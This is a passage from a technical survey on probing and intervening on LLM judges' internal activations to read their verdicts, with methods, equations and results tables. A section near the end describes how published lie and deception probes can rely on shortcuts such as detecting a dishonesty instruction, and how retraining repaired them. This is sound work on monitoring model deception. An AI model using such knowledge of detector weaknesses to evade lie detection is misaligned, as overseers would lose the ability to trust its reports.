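Training on ordinary items and testing on adversarial ones avoids much of the problem. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.1-70B in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*. They wrote each comparison twice, once ending in "Choice 1" and once in "Choice 2", and subtracted one version's last-token activation from the other's to remove whatever the two shared, such as the topic. The only labels used to train the probes came from LLMBar's ordinary subsets.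 Every method did worse on the adversarial subsets, but the probes' performance fell less than prompting's on all but one of them. The probes could not have learned from their labels that the better-looking answer loses, so their advantage is better evidence of information about quality, even though the experiment involved far fewer judges.

Maiya and colleagues read the last layer. In a sweep across layers on MT-Bench, their supervised probes stopped improving 40% to 50% of the way through the network and stayed equally good to the end. A middle layer therefore has no inherent advantage for reading preferences, and the last layer can work just as well at a token that states the choice.

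### Predicting the gain from length

The accuracy of the length-only classifier also serves as a diagnostic. A researcher can compute it from a small labelled sample before running any judge, and Mukherjee and Sitaram found that it predicts how much the lens probe will gain over the stated verdict. Ranking the eight benchmarks on both quantities gives differences in rank, d, whose squares add up to 8. The rank correlation is then

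1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1)) = 1 − 48/504 = 0.90

An exact permutation test over the 40,320 possible orderings of eight benchmarks gives p = 0.005 for the relation between the length classifier's accuracy and the gain. The relation also holds across the 400 combinations of judge and benchmark, where the gain is about 0.05 larger for each 0.1 increase in the classifier's accuracy. Controlling for judge accuracy leaves the correlation at 0.90, so the relation does not merely reflect weak judges. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest, as a rule of thumb, reading the activations when a classifier that uses only length reaches an accuracy of about 0.75.

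They interpret the correlation as a sign that length biases the judge's output stage while better information remains inside the model. But a probe that had only learned length from the labels would show the same pattern, because it too would gain most where length predicts the label. The length-only classifier uses no activations, yet its accuracy gains over the stated verdict on each benchmark also have a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the diagnostic. Researchers can use the diagnostic to identify where a labelled probe is likely to help, but the evidence about what the probe reads comes from the controls for surface features.

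### Scoring one answer at a time

Judges can also score a single answer against a rubric, a description of what each score means. Mukherjee and Sitaram expected no advantage from reading inside the model here, because length and position can't bias a choice between answers when there is only one. They tested 50 judges on one set of human-scored answers in Indian languages and 44 on another, with 80 scores from each judge. They used separate data to pick the best layer for each judge. That layer beat the final layer for 52% of the judges on one set and 50% on the other, as we would expect if the layers were equally good.

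It is also what we would expect if none of the readings worked. The stated score, the best layer and a probe all had average rank correlations with human scores between −0.053 and 0.017. When the stated scores are unrelated to the human ones, the data can hardly show whether the output loses information. Judges do not always fail this badly on such material. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) found that 42 judges on two Indic benchmarks reached 58% to 66% of human agreement on subjective rubrics. The expectation is also debatable, since a judge could score a long answer too high without comparing it with anything.

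Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, found an advantage for internal readings in the same format. At the position where the judge is about to write a score, they apply the unembedding matrix to every layer's activation and keep only the logits for the possible scores. They then combine the layers:

combined logit for score s = Σ w_l · (logit for s at layer l)

A softmax turns the combined logits into probabilities, and the final score is the expected value, Σ s · P(s). The weights w are either equal for all layers or fitted once per model on a small labelled set. The table gives rank correlations with human scores, averaged over three datasets and over prompts with and without reasoning.

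| Judge | Final layer, likeliest score | Final layer, expected score | All layers, equal weights | All layers, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.349 | 0.352 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.386 | 0.429 | 0.482 | 0.484 |
| InternLM3-8B | 0.417 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.501 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.474 | 0.499 | 0.509 | 0.531 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.498 | 0.530 | 0.537 | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.519 | 0.495 | 0.569 | 0.570 |

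The extra layers should be compared with the expected score from the final layer, because both methods then use the whole probability distribution. Weighting the layers equally adds 0.03 on average, and fitting the weights adds 0.05. Selection cannot explain the gain from equal weights, because nobody picks a layer after seeing the results. That gain is 0.04 when the judge scores immediately and 0.02 when it reasons first.

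Part of the improvement may come from flatter probabilities rather than from information in the middle layers. If the early layers barely distinguish between the scores, averaging their logits with the final layer's mainly shrinks the differences between the scores' logits. The softmax then spreads probability more evenly, and the expected score gives more weight to the less likely scores. Dividing the final layer's logits by a constant would have a similar effect without using any other layer.

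Lai and colleagues combined layers because the best single layer changed from dataset to dataset. A layer tuned on one set of ratings could therefore easily be a poor choice for the next.

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, provide further evidence against a general null. Two judges scored 1,600 news summaries on four criteria, and probes read the last prompt token at layer 53, about 85% of the way through each network. The measure of agreement with experts, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. These are the results for probes on the full activation:

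| Criterion | Gemma 3, stated score | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, stated score | Qwen 3.5, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.679 | 0.590 | 0.679 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.555 | 0.532 | 0.615 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.581 | −0.106 | 0.587 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.517 | 0.521 | 0.578 |

The probes do better in seven of the eight comparisons, although the gains on relevance are small and could be due to chance. Because only the probes were fitted to expert labels, Haldar and colleagues also used those labels to fit a model to the judge's stated output. This improved the agreement, but a probe on selected features of the activations still did better. The random split put summaries of the same articles, and from the same summarization systems, in both the training and test sets. Detecting which system wrote a summary could therefore have improved a probe's results, though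 statistics of the summary text alone predicted the ratings poorly.

A trained probe does not always improve on the output. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, found that judge models' scores cluster near the top of the scale, which produces many ties. They compared the stated score with a probability-weighted score (again an expected value from the final layer) and with a linear probe at the position where the model is about to give its rating.

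| Judge | Pairs ranked correctly: stated | Weighted | Probe | Correlation with ratings: stated | Weighted | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Prometheus-v2-7B | 0.66 | Fails | 0.73 | 0.36 | Fails | 0.40 |

For Phi-4, the output probabilities already contained everything the probe recovered about pairs. The probe did better than the output probabilities for Qwen3-14B, whose score probabilities were unreliable, and for Prometheus, which did not follow the prompt used to get them. For two of the three judges, the probe was worse than the stated score at predicting actual ratings, perhaps because its training objective pushed its scores towards the extremes.

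These probes also scored about 0.9 on JudgeBench for Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, while probes on Mukherjee and Sitaram's 50 judges, which include both models, averaged 0.55. The training data differed, and Girrbach and colleagues scored each answer separately instead of showing the judge both. Neither difference obviously explains such a large gap, so neither figure is a safe guide to how much judges represent about JudgeBench answers.

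Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest that the rubric results are compatible because internal readings help when the output stage introduces the error, whether through surface features or badly calibrated score probabilities. This fits Qwen3-14B and Prometheus well. The explanation would be stronger if researchers measured the output error beforehand, for example by counting ties, because it fits any result if the only sign of an output error is that a probe does better.

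### Predicting whether a verdict will flip

In all these experiments, the probe's target is a human opinion. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, chose a target that depends only on the judge, which is whether it will prefer a different answer if the two answers swap places. They gave four small judges 534 JudgeBench pairs in both orders, and each judge flipped between 31% and 50% of its verdicts. On a sample of 100 pairs, repeating the original order changed no verdict, so random variation does not explain the flips.

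The probe reads the residual stream just before the verdict token in the first order. Shaik and colleagues fixed four candidate depths beforehand (25%, 50%, 75% and the second-to-last layer) and picked among them on validation data. They compared the probe with a baseline that combines the judge's stated confidence, the logits for the two verdicts, the answers' lengths and the judge's choice. These are the AUROCs:

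| Judge | Baseline, JudgeBench | Probe, JudgeBench | Same method on MT-Bench, without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.734 |

The activations therefore contain information about the judge's own behaviour that these output measures miss. The probe might detect that a pair is close or difficult, or something specific to position. It also worked on a second benchmark without new labels, while the LLMBar preference probe failed on RewardBench 2. This contrast is only suggestive, because LLMBar is adversarial and the judges differ. It might arise because a judge's sensitivity to order is fairly stable across benchmarks, while the cues that predict human labels change.

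### Whose verdict a probe reads

On adversarial LLMBar, the judge's verdict, averaged over both response orders, is wrong on 54% of items. The residual-stream probe is wrong on 15%, so the two must disagree on at least 39% of items. Either the judge internally computes a more accurate verdict than the one it outputs, or the probe computes a more accurate verdict itself from the judge's features.

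The best evidence that a model's activations hold a better verdict than its output comes from methods that use no human labels. Maiya and colleagues took the differences between "Choice 1" and "Choice 2" activations and found the single direction along which they varied most. Finding this direction requires no human preferences, though somebody still has to decide which end means "better". In Llama-3.1-70B, six datasets on subjects as different as news summaries and the order of events gave mostly similar directions. For nearly every model tested, these label-free probes agreed with human labels more often than prompting in both orders did. It would be a strange coincidence if the main difference between the two completions matched human preferences across so many tasks but was unrelated to the model's own assessment. Equal-weight layer averaging also uses no human labels, and it usually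 moves the score closer to human ratings.

There is also evidence that the requested format can distort a verdict. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two sentences at 3 out of 5 but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The paper traces both kinds of answer to shared components in the middle and later layers, followed by separate components for each format. If one assessment feeds several output formats, an internal reading could be closer to that assessment than any single output.

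A supervised probe learns the standard in its labels, which is the case for calling it a better judge rather than a better reading of the model's own verdict. The fluency scores from Haldar and colleagues illustrate this. Their rubric asked for summaries without formatting problems, and every summary in the dataset was in lower case. A judge that gave low scores may have applied the rubric correctly, while the experts evidently did not penalize the lower case. The probe agreed with the experts because it had learned their standard, so its high agreement does not show that the judge internally rated the summaries as fluent.

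Even a lens probe, which uses only the judge's own preferences at each layer, can produce a verdict that appears at none of those layers. Suppose that a positive reading favours the longer answer. On an item where the longer answer is worse, a middle layer reads +2.0 and the final layer +1.5. On an item where it is better, they read +2.0 and +2.5. Both layers favour the longer answer on both items. A probe that subtracts the middle reading from the final one gets −0.5 and +0.5, and is right both times. The activations contain evidence about quality, but the correct verdict on the first item appears only when the probe combines the two readings.

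Two results on LLMBar fit this example. Averaging the lens readings over all layers gave an accuracy of 0.461, and the untrained lens was wrong at every depth. Both results would also fit a model that encodes the correct verdict in coordinates the logit lens cannot decode.

Mukherjee and Sitaram leave open whether a judge uses what their probes find. Maiya and colleagues tested this for their own directions by removing them from the last token's activations at every layer while the judge answered an ordinary prompt. The judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, changed by at most 0.03. This is evidence that the judge doesn't need those directions to reach its verdict, though it may have had other copies of the information. The test also used a different token from the probes, which read a choice the researchers had already written, while the judge still had to make one. Maiya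 and colleagues suggest that the probes may detect whether the model agrees with a completed statement, which may not use the same features as deciding what to say.

For the supervised probes on LLMBar, the better-judge explanation has more support. The probes depend on labels from the same adversarial set and transfer poorly. Training on such labels can also improve a judge's performance on that set. With 256 labels and four judges, accuracy rose from 0.437 to 0.774 with a lens probe and to 0.881 with light fine-tuning, which changes the judge itself. The label-free readings are better candidates for the judge's own assessment, but closer agreement with people is imperfect evidence that they capture it, because the judge's own verdict may differ from theirs. Mukherjee and colleagues found that, on subjective rubrics, judges agreed with one another as much as humans agreed with one another,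 but judges agreed much less with humans.

A better test would use items on which the judge's verdict consistently differs from the human label, in both orders, in several output formats and after reasoning. If a probe trained on other items matches the human label on these, it is acting as a better judge. The case that it reads the judge's own view is much stronger if it matches the judge's verdict on these items and elsewhere differs from the stated verdict mainly where that verdict changes with order or format.

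## Intervention experiments on where a verdict is set

A probe can show that a judge's activations predict a label, but the judge might reach the same verdict without that information. To find out which activations affect the verdict, a researcher has to change some of them while the model runs and see what happens to the output.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Take the earlier example of a judge that compares two plain lines with a polished page of verse. With the plain lines first, the judge outputs "A". With the order swapped, it outputs "B". To patch layer 20 of a 40-layer judge, a researcher takes three steps:

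1. Run the first prompt and store the activation that leaves layer 20 at the last token, where the judge is about to answer.
2. Run the second prompt as far as layer 20 and replace its last-token activation with the stored one.
3. Let layers 21 to 40 run as usual and read the verdict.

If the output changes from "B" to "A", the stored activation held enough information to determine the verdict. At the input, the last token is the same in both prompts, so the patch cannot change the output. After layer 40, the output depends only on the last token's activation, so the patch always produces "A". The experiment shows where between these two points the output changes.

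A failed patch is harder to interpret. Even if the stored activation contained the verdict, layers 21 to 40 can still attend to the other tokens of the second prompt and may bring back the information for "B".

Ablation removes something. A researcher can set a module's output to zero, or remove a single direction û of length 1 from an activation:

h′ = h − (h · û) û

Removing the component of the activation h = (3, 4) along û = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). If the verdict changes, it depended on the removed component. But removing almost any large component damages a model, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of removing random components of the same size.

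Steering adds a direction instead, with a chosen strength a:

h′ = h + a û

It tests whether a push along that direction moves the verdict, which a probe's accuracy can't show.

### Verdicts flip before a lens can read them

Mukherjee and Sitaram patched 41 of their judges at the last token, using activations from a run on the same item with its two answers swapped. They tried ten depths and defined the causal depth as the shallowest one at which the patch changed the verdict on more than half of the items. The median causal depth was 0.58, while a lens first matched the judge's final verdict at a median depth of 0.91. The causal depth was the shallower of the two in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements.

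Neighbouring tested depths are about a tenth of the network apart, and each judge was tested on only 8 to 12 items. A patch that truly flips 40% of verdicts will still flip at least five out of eight about 17% of the time. Because the causal depth is the shallowest depth that passes, such errors make it look earlier than it is. But the gap between the medians is about three times the spacing between tested depths, and most judges show the same order, so these errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

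The swap also works only for judges whose output changes with it. A judge that always prefers the first answer outputs "A" in both runs, so a patch cannot flip its output. This may be why two judges never reached a majority at any depth and dropped out of the comparison.

A layer can determine a verdict that a lens can't read if the verdict lies in different coordinates from the ones the lens uses. In the earlier two-number example, later layers swap the irrelevant entry c with the truth value t. Patching a true claim's activation into a false claim's run transfers t, so the output flips. The logit lens reads c, so its result doesn't reflect the change in t.

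Different coordinates are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A tuned lens can be trained to correct for them, yet on easy items the verdict appeared at the same depth with the tuned lens as with the logit lens.

The layer may instead hold the information needed to compute the verdict, but not yet the verdict itself. Let m be +1 if the plain lines are the better answer and −1 if the page of verse is. Let r be +1 if the plain lines come first and −1 if they come second. The judge should output "A" when m × r is positive. No weighted sum of m and r gives their product, so neither a lens nor a linear probe can read the right letter from this layer. A patch still flips the verdict, because it copies both numbers and the later layers combine them.

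Mukherjee and Sitaram similarly suggest that middle layers hold the deciding information in a form that later layers can use but a linear probe can't yet recover. Their probes predicted human labels, so a good test would be to train a probe at every layer to predict the judge's own verdict instead.

When a judge scores one answer against a rubric, the decision forms much later, at a relative depth of 0.9 to 1.0. This format has no second answer to swap, so the figure is not strictly comparable with the 0.58 for pairwise verdicts. Still, it suggests that a layer suitable for reading a pairwise verdict may be too early for a rubric score.

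Causal depth barely correlates (0.06) with a probe's gain over the stated verdict. This makes sense because causal depth measures where the judge's own verdict is set, right or wrong, while the gain depends on how well the activations predict human labels and how often the verdict misses them. A judge's verdict could be set early and be wrong while its activations still hold plenty of information that a probe can use. A moderate relation is still possible, though, because with 39 judges the 95% interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.37, and errors in the measured depths would pull the correlation towards zero.

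### Attribution points to later layers

Removing components one at a time requires a new run for each, so researchers often estimate their importance from a single run. Direct logit attribution uses the fact that the final activation is a sum. Leaving aside the final rescaling,

logit(A) − logit(B) = Σ (u(A) − u(B)) · o

where u(A) and u(B) are the unembedding rows for the two letters, and o is each module's output in turn, with the starting vector as one more term. Each term is the module's direct contribution to the verdict.

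A module's attribution leaves out its effect through later modules. Suppose a module adds 0.2 to the difference directly and also writes something that leads later modules to add 0.9. Removing the module lowers the difference by 1.1, but its attribution is 0.2.

Mukherjee and Sitaram traced the components behind their judges' biases and found that most of the effect was indirect, with 82% passing through later modules, more of it through feedforward modules than through attention. The correlation between ranking components by attribution and ranking them by the effect of removing them was only 0.31, and it was below 0.5 for 95% of the judges. Attribution peaked at layer 30 and causal effect at layer 18. The judges differ in their number of layers, so the gap between the two peaks matters more than the exact layers.

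The correlation was almost the same (0.32) in reward models, which output a number instead of a written verdict. A check against random components showed that an earlier estimate for those models, about 0.97, was an artifact.

Researchers who pick a readout layer by attribution therefore tend to choose the layers that write the verdict to the output, and may miss the earlier layers that shape it.

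### Removing a bias does not fix the verdict

Ablation can also test whether a known bias explains a judge's errors. An attention module has several heads, each of which moves information between tokens separately. Removing the heads with the most influence on position bias reduced that bias by 33% to 54%, while removing random heads reduced it by about 3%. Removing heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others.

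Mukherjee and Sitaram found a direction in each judge's residual stream that tracks answer length, and removed it. Their measure of length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference the opposite way. Agreement with human labels did not change.

The lack of improvement after removing length bias counts against the simple account in which a judge computes the better verdict internally and length bias then overrides it at the output. If that account were right, removing the bias should improve the judge's verdicts, at least on benchmarks where longer answers are usually worse. Mukherjee and Sitaram conclude that the useful information has to be recovered by reading the activations, but the result also fits the earlier suggestion that the probe computes the better verdict itself rather than reading it from the judge.

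### A shared evaluator and separate formats

Feldhus and colleagues used interventions to study why a judge's verdict can change with the requested format. They studied five models on five tasks. Each task had two versions, one answered with a rating from 1 to 5 and the other with a label such as "Yes" or "No". For each task, they paired prompts with opposite correct answers, such as one with a grammatical sentence and one with an ungrammatical sentence.

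Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections between components on the grammar task, too many to patch one by one, so Feldhus and colleagues shortlisted connections with a gradient-based estimate. Unlike direct logit attribution, a gradient includes effects that pass through later modules, though it is accurate only for small changes. They then checked the shortlist by patching. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating between the paired prompts. Restoring random connections recovered almost none.

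The components that both formats share are in the middle and later layers. Feldhus and colleagues call these components the Latent Evaluator, and they call the components that serve only one format Task Formatters.

The evaluator is fairly specialized for judging in most of the five models, but removing it also damaged factual knowledge, so it is not used for judging alone. Without it, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48%, though removing equally many random components lowered it to about 20%. In four of the five models, removing the evaluator did less damage than the random removal on every knowledge test but one. Gemma-3-12B was the exception. Its accuracy on the clinical questions fell from 79% to 18% when the evaluator was removed, but only to about 56% when random components were removed.

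The most direct test of whether two formats share a verdict is to patch activations from one into the other. Feldhus and colleagues copied the evaluator's activations from a prompt where it gave a rating of 5 into a label prompt that would normally produce a negative answer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the answer became positive. An asterisk marks results from 26 pairs or fewer.

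| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100* | 91.7* | 25.0* | 14.9 | 0 |
| Entailment | 99.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Similarity | 100 | 5.1 | – | 50.0 | 96.8 |
| Review sentiment | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Response quality | 100 | 41.2 | 22.2* | 7.7* | 5.3* |

Qwen2.5-7B fits the account of a shared verdict very well, but in 11 of the 24 combinations fewer than 10% of answers flipped. Feldhus and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the formatters. For example, entailment has three possible labels, and they argue that the copied signal spreads across all three without making any of them the most likely. They acknowledge that a failure could also mean the evaluator's activations are specific to a format.

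The steering results support that second explanation more strongly than the paper suggests. A direction taken from grammar ratings, added to entailment prompts, raised the average rating from about 3 to above 4.9 in four of the five models, and to 4.2 in Gemma-3-12B. Random directions of the same size lowered the ratings in all 20 runs on Gemma-3-12B, so the size of the added vector doesn't account for the increase. But a direction taken from yes-or-no similarity prompts, added to similarity ratings, changed the average by between −0.78 and +0.43. The rating formatter is unlikely to be the cause of this failure, because it responded well to directions from other rating tasks. The two formats may use the same components but represent the verdict along different directions within them. If so, a probe trained on one format could fail on the other even at the right layer.

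An intervention can also supply a readout. Feldhus and colleagues trained a direction in one attention head so that copying an activation's value along that direction from one run into another made the second run reproduce the first run's rating. The training used the model's own ratings and no human labels. Scores read along this direction often correlated with human ratings about as well as a supervised probe's scores did. However, the expected rating computed from the final layer's output probabilities correlated better than these scores in 13 of 15 comparisons, and both exceptions were in Llama-3.1-8B.

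### The best probe is a weak lever

If the best direction for reading a judgement were also the best one for changing it, a single experiment could settle both questions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tests this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using a family of directions:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w points along Δμ. As λ shrinks, w gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot.

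Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated entries with Δμ = (2, 1) and variances of 4 and 0.25 within each class. At λ = 0, dividing each difference by its variance gives the weights (0.5, 4), so the probe relies mostly on the second entry. If the activations are Gaussian, this probe has an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for the difference of means. But if the output responds only to movement along Δμ, a push along the probe's weights has 55% of the effect of an equally long push along Δμ.

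The study found much the same for truthfulness in real models. Stronger steering changes more of a model's behaviour, so the study compared directions at the same level of side effect, measured by the change in next-token probabilities on neutral sentences. The best probes scored 0.96 to 0.97, but steering along a direction near the best probe raised the likelihood of true answers over false ones only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the difference of means. In Gemma, the difference of means steered the model despite an AUROC of only 0.60. These results extend Marks and Tegmark's earlier finding that the difference of means influenced a model's output more than a logistic probe did.

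The goals of probing and steering conflict less for sentiment. The best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better. Much of that gain disappeared when probing and steering used the same texts, so the best steering direction depends partly on the prompts. But in every model and for both concepts, the best directions for steering were still closer to the difference of means than the best directions for probing.

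The study repeated the test at ten depths from one-eighth to seven-eighths of each network. The order held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the difference of means did not steer the model. The two abilities also change differently with depth. Each cell in this table for truthfulness gives the best probe's AUROC, then the steering effect of the difference of means, measured as the gain in the log-likelihood of the true answer over the best false one.

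| Relative depth | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.931 / 0.31 | 0.916 / 0.20 | 0.894 / 0.13 |
| 0.31 | 0.946 / 0.46 | 0.932 / 0.27 | 0.927 / 0.25 |
| 0.44 | 0.960 / 0.33 | 0.961 / 0.60 | 0.968 / 0.56 |
| 0.56 | 0.952 / 0.12 | 0.965 / 0.29 | 0.964 / 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.939 / 0.04 | 0.955 / 0.10 | 0.953 / 0.03 |
| 0.88 | 0.937 / 0.01 | 0.945 / 0.14 | 0.949 / 0.03 |

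The AUROC for each model and concept varied by at most 0.04 from three-eighths of the depth onwards, while the steering effect on truthfulness peaked near the middle and then largely vanished. Each layer had its own limit on side effects, so the steering effects are not exactly comparable between layers. In Llama, however, steering at layer 28 had far less effect than at layer 14, even though the limit was higher at layer 28.

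Steering for sentiment still worked in the upper layers. Its effect was strongest at the last depth tested in Llama and Qwen, although it weakened somewhat in Gemma. Steering also affected Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges more at later layers, where the effect per unit of steering strength rose from 0.13 at 20% depth to 0.47 at 50% and 1.70 at 90%. This is probably because both experiments measured the probabilities of particular next words, such as "great" or "A", which steering at a late layer can raise directly. Steering towards truth in general favours no particular word, so it may need further layers after it to turn it into a preference for the right answer.

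For truthfulness, a researcher who chose a layer from probe scores alone could therefore pick one where the direction barely affects the answers any more. The evidence covers only three models and one truthfulness dataset. Also, a larger margin for the true answer does not always change which answer the model prefers.

### Which question each intervention answers

The right intervention depends on what the researcher wants to know about a readout point.

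| Question | Experiment | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| From what depth can this token's activation determine the verdict? | Patch it at each layer from a run with the opposite verdict | Later layers may bring the original verdict back from other tokens |
| Does the verdict depend on this component or direction? | Ablate it and compare with random ones of the same size | Another copy of the information may hide the dependence |
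| Can this direction change the verdict? | Steer along it and compare directions at equal side effects | The push may produce activations that never occur normally |
| Do two tasks or formats share a verdict direction? | Take the direction from one and steer the other | A failure may come from the output stage |

Patching is the most useful guide to which layer to probe for the model's own verdict, and the probe should then be trained on the model's verdicts instead of human labels. A probe meant to predict human labels still needs to be tested on labelled data, and none of these experiments can replace that test.

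## Tests of rules for choosing the readout point

The layer that scores highest in a sweep usually does so partly by luck, so its score overstates how well it will do on new data. The size of the overstatement depends on how many layers are compared and how similar their errors are.

### Why the best layer's score is too high

Suppose a model has 32 layers, all with a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of 32 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.07 on average, so the best observed score averages 0.80 + 0.02 × 2.07 = 0.841, although no layer is better than any other. With 80 layers, the largest draw averages 2.43 and the best observed score averages 0.849.

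In practice the errors are correlated. If any two layers' errors have correlation ρ, each error splits into a part that all layers share and a part of the layer's own:

error = 0.02 · (√ρ · shared + √(1 − ρ) · own)

The shared part raises or lowers every score together, so it can't help one layer win, and it averages out to zero. Only the layers' own parts inflate the best score:

inflation = 0.02 · √(1 − ρ) · m(n)

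| Layers | m(n) | Best score, independent errors | Best score, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.841 | 0.813 |
| 80 | 2.43 | 0.849 | 0.815 |

The correlation matters far more here than the number of layers. Even a 0.013 inflation produces a false finding when the researcher compares the highest score with one that involved no choice. For example, the highest-scoring of 32 equally good layers will beat the last layer by 0.013 on average.

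In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in 16 language models. They trained probes at 12 layers of each model to recover facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter. Depending on the task, accuracy at the best layer was 0.001 to 0.019 higher than accuracy at a layer chosen on separate data. Each task had 800 examples, so at a true accuracy of 80% the standard error would be 0.014. With m(12) = 1.63, the formula gives an inflation of 0.023 for independent errors and 0.007 for errors with a correlation of 0.9, which is about the size they observed.

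The effect can be much larger on small datasets. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, studied networks trained on brain-wave recordings instead of text. They define a selection penalty:

penalty = (best test score of any layer) − (test score of the layer chosen on validation data)

The penalty averaged 0.034 over 36 combinations of model, dataset and training condition, and reached 0.191 in one of them. In nine of the 36, choosing the layer on test scores reversed the comparison between that layer and the output layer. Inflation accounts for only part of the penalty. Some of the benchmarks test on only two or four people, so a layer that suits the people in the validation data may really be worse for the people in the test data.

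### Choosing on one set and scoring on another

The remedy is to choose the layer on validation data and report its score on test data that played no part in the choice. When there are too few examples for three separate sets, nested cross-validation reuses them. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used it to predict whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct would solve a programming task, reading the last prompt token before the model had written any code. The procedure for the 444 tasks was:

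1. Set aside a random fifth of the tasks.
2. Compare the layers by five-part cross-validation on the rest.
3. Retrain the probe at the winning layer on everything outside the set-aside fifth, and score it once on that fifth.
4. Repeat from the start with 50 different random splits.

The average AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a classifier given only the prompt's length. Layer 30 was chosen in 16 of the 50 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. The cross-validated scores of all eight candidate layers were between 0.873 and 0.878, so the choice could easily vary between splits. The 0.881 is therefore the score of the whole procedure of choosing a layer and training on it, not of layer 30 alone.

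The reported interval of ±0.008 describes variation between splits of the same 444 tasks, so it understates how much the score would vary with new tasks. The search was also narrow, which nested cross-validation can't correct. Di Cicco stored only layers 29 to 36 of a 36-layer model, and the scores were highest near the shallow end of that range, so an untested middle layer may be better.

A validated sweep can take little compute. The detectors in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* read the layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC out of 32, or the earliest such layer if several tied. The sweep used difference-of-means probes, which need only two averages per layer. It used only training data, so the choice of layer could not bias the scores on the evaluation sets.

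### When validation rewards a shortcut

Using held-out data protects against choosing a layer that scored well by chance, but not against choosing one where the probe relies on a shortcut that works equally well in the training and validation data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt eight published truth, lie and deception probes and chose a layer for each by its AUROC on held-out training data. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, the chosen layers were mostly in the middle, but they were layers 4 and 5 for two of the probes.

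An early layer could separate the training data for both of those probes without representing lies. One probe is trained on factual statements that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest, so it may only need to detect the instruction. The other compares the activations over "Yes" and "No" after the question "Are you being deceptive?", and almost any layer can distinguish those two words.

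The researchers therefore chose layers for these two probes on a separate dataset in which characters have a reason to deceive, which gave layers 22 and 36. The probes still scored only 0.438 and 0.655 on a test where both true and false answers followed a prompt telling the model to play someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In this case, changing the training data helped far more than changing the layer. A new probe scored 0.976 on the same test after training on data that included questions the model had been told to answer wrongly, so that obeying the instruction meant giving a false answer. The researchers also chose this probe's layer by ordinary validation, but on data where a probe could no longer succeed by detecting obedience instead of truth.

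### Criteria that need no labels

Wang and colleagues tested whether a researcher could skip the sweep and use some property of the activations to choose a good layer. They compared three existing properties that need no labels in the experiments on wrong answers described earlier.

Effective rank, which they compute by a method called RankMe, estimates how many directions the activations spread over. For each layer, they stack one activation per answer into a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure the spread along each independent direction. If p is each direction's share of the total, then

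effective rank = exp(−Σ p · log p)

One rule is to pick the layer with the highest effective rank, on the theory that richer activations are easier to separate. Effective rank is the exponential of an entropy, so four equal shares give an effective rank of 4. The entropy has the same form as the one Skean and colleagues measured, but is taken across answers instead of across the tokens of one prompt.

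Curvature is the average angle at which a path turns, where the points on the path are the activations of successive tokens. A path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) is straight, but moving the last point to (1, 1) makes it turn 90 degrees. The rule is to pick the layer with the straightest path, because earlier research had linked straight paths to good performance.

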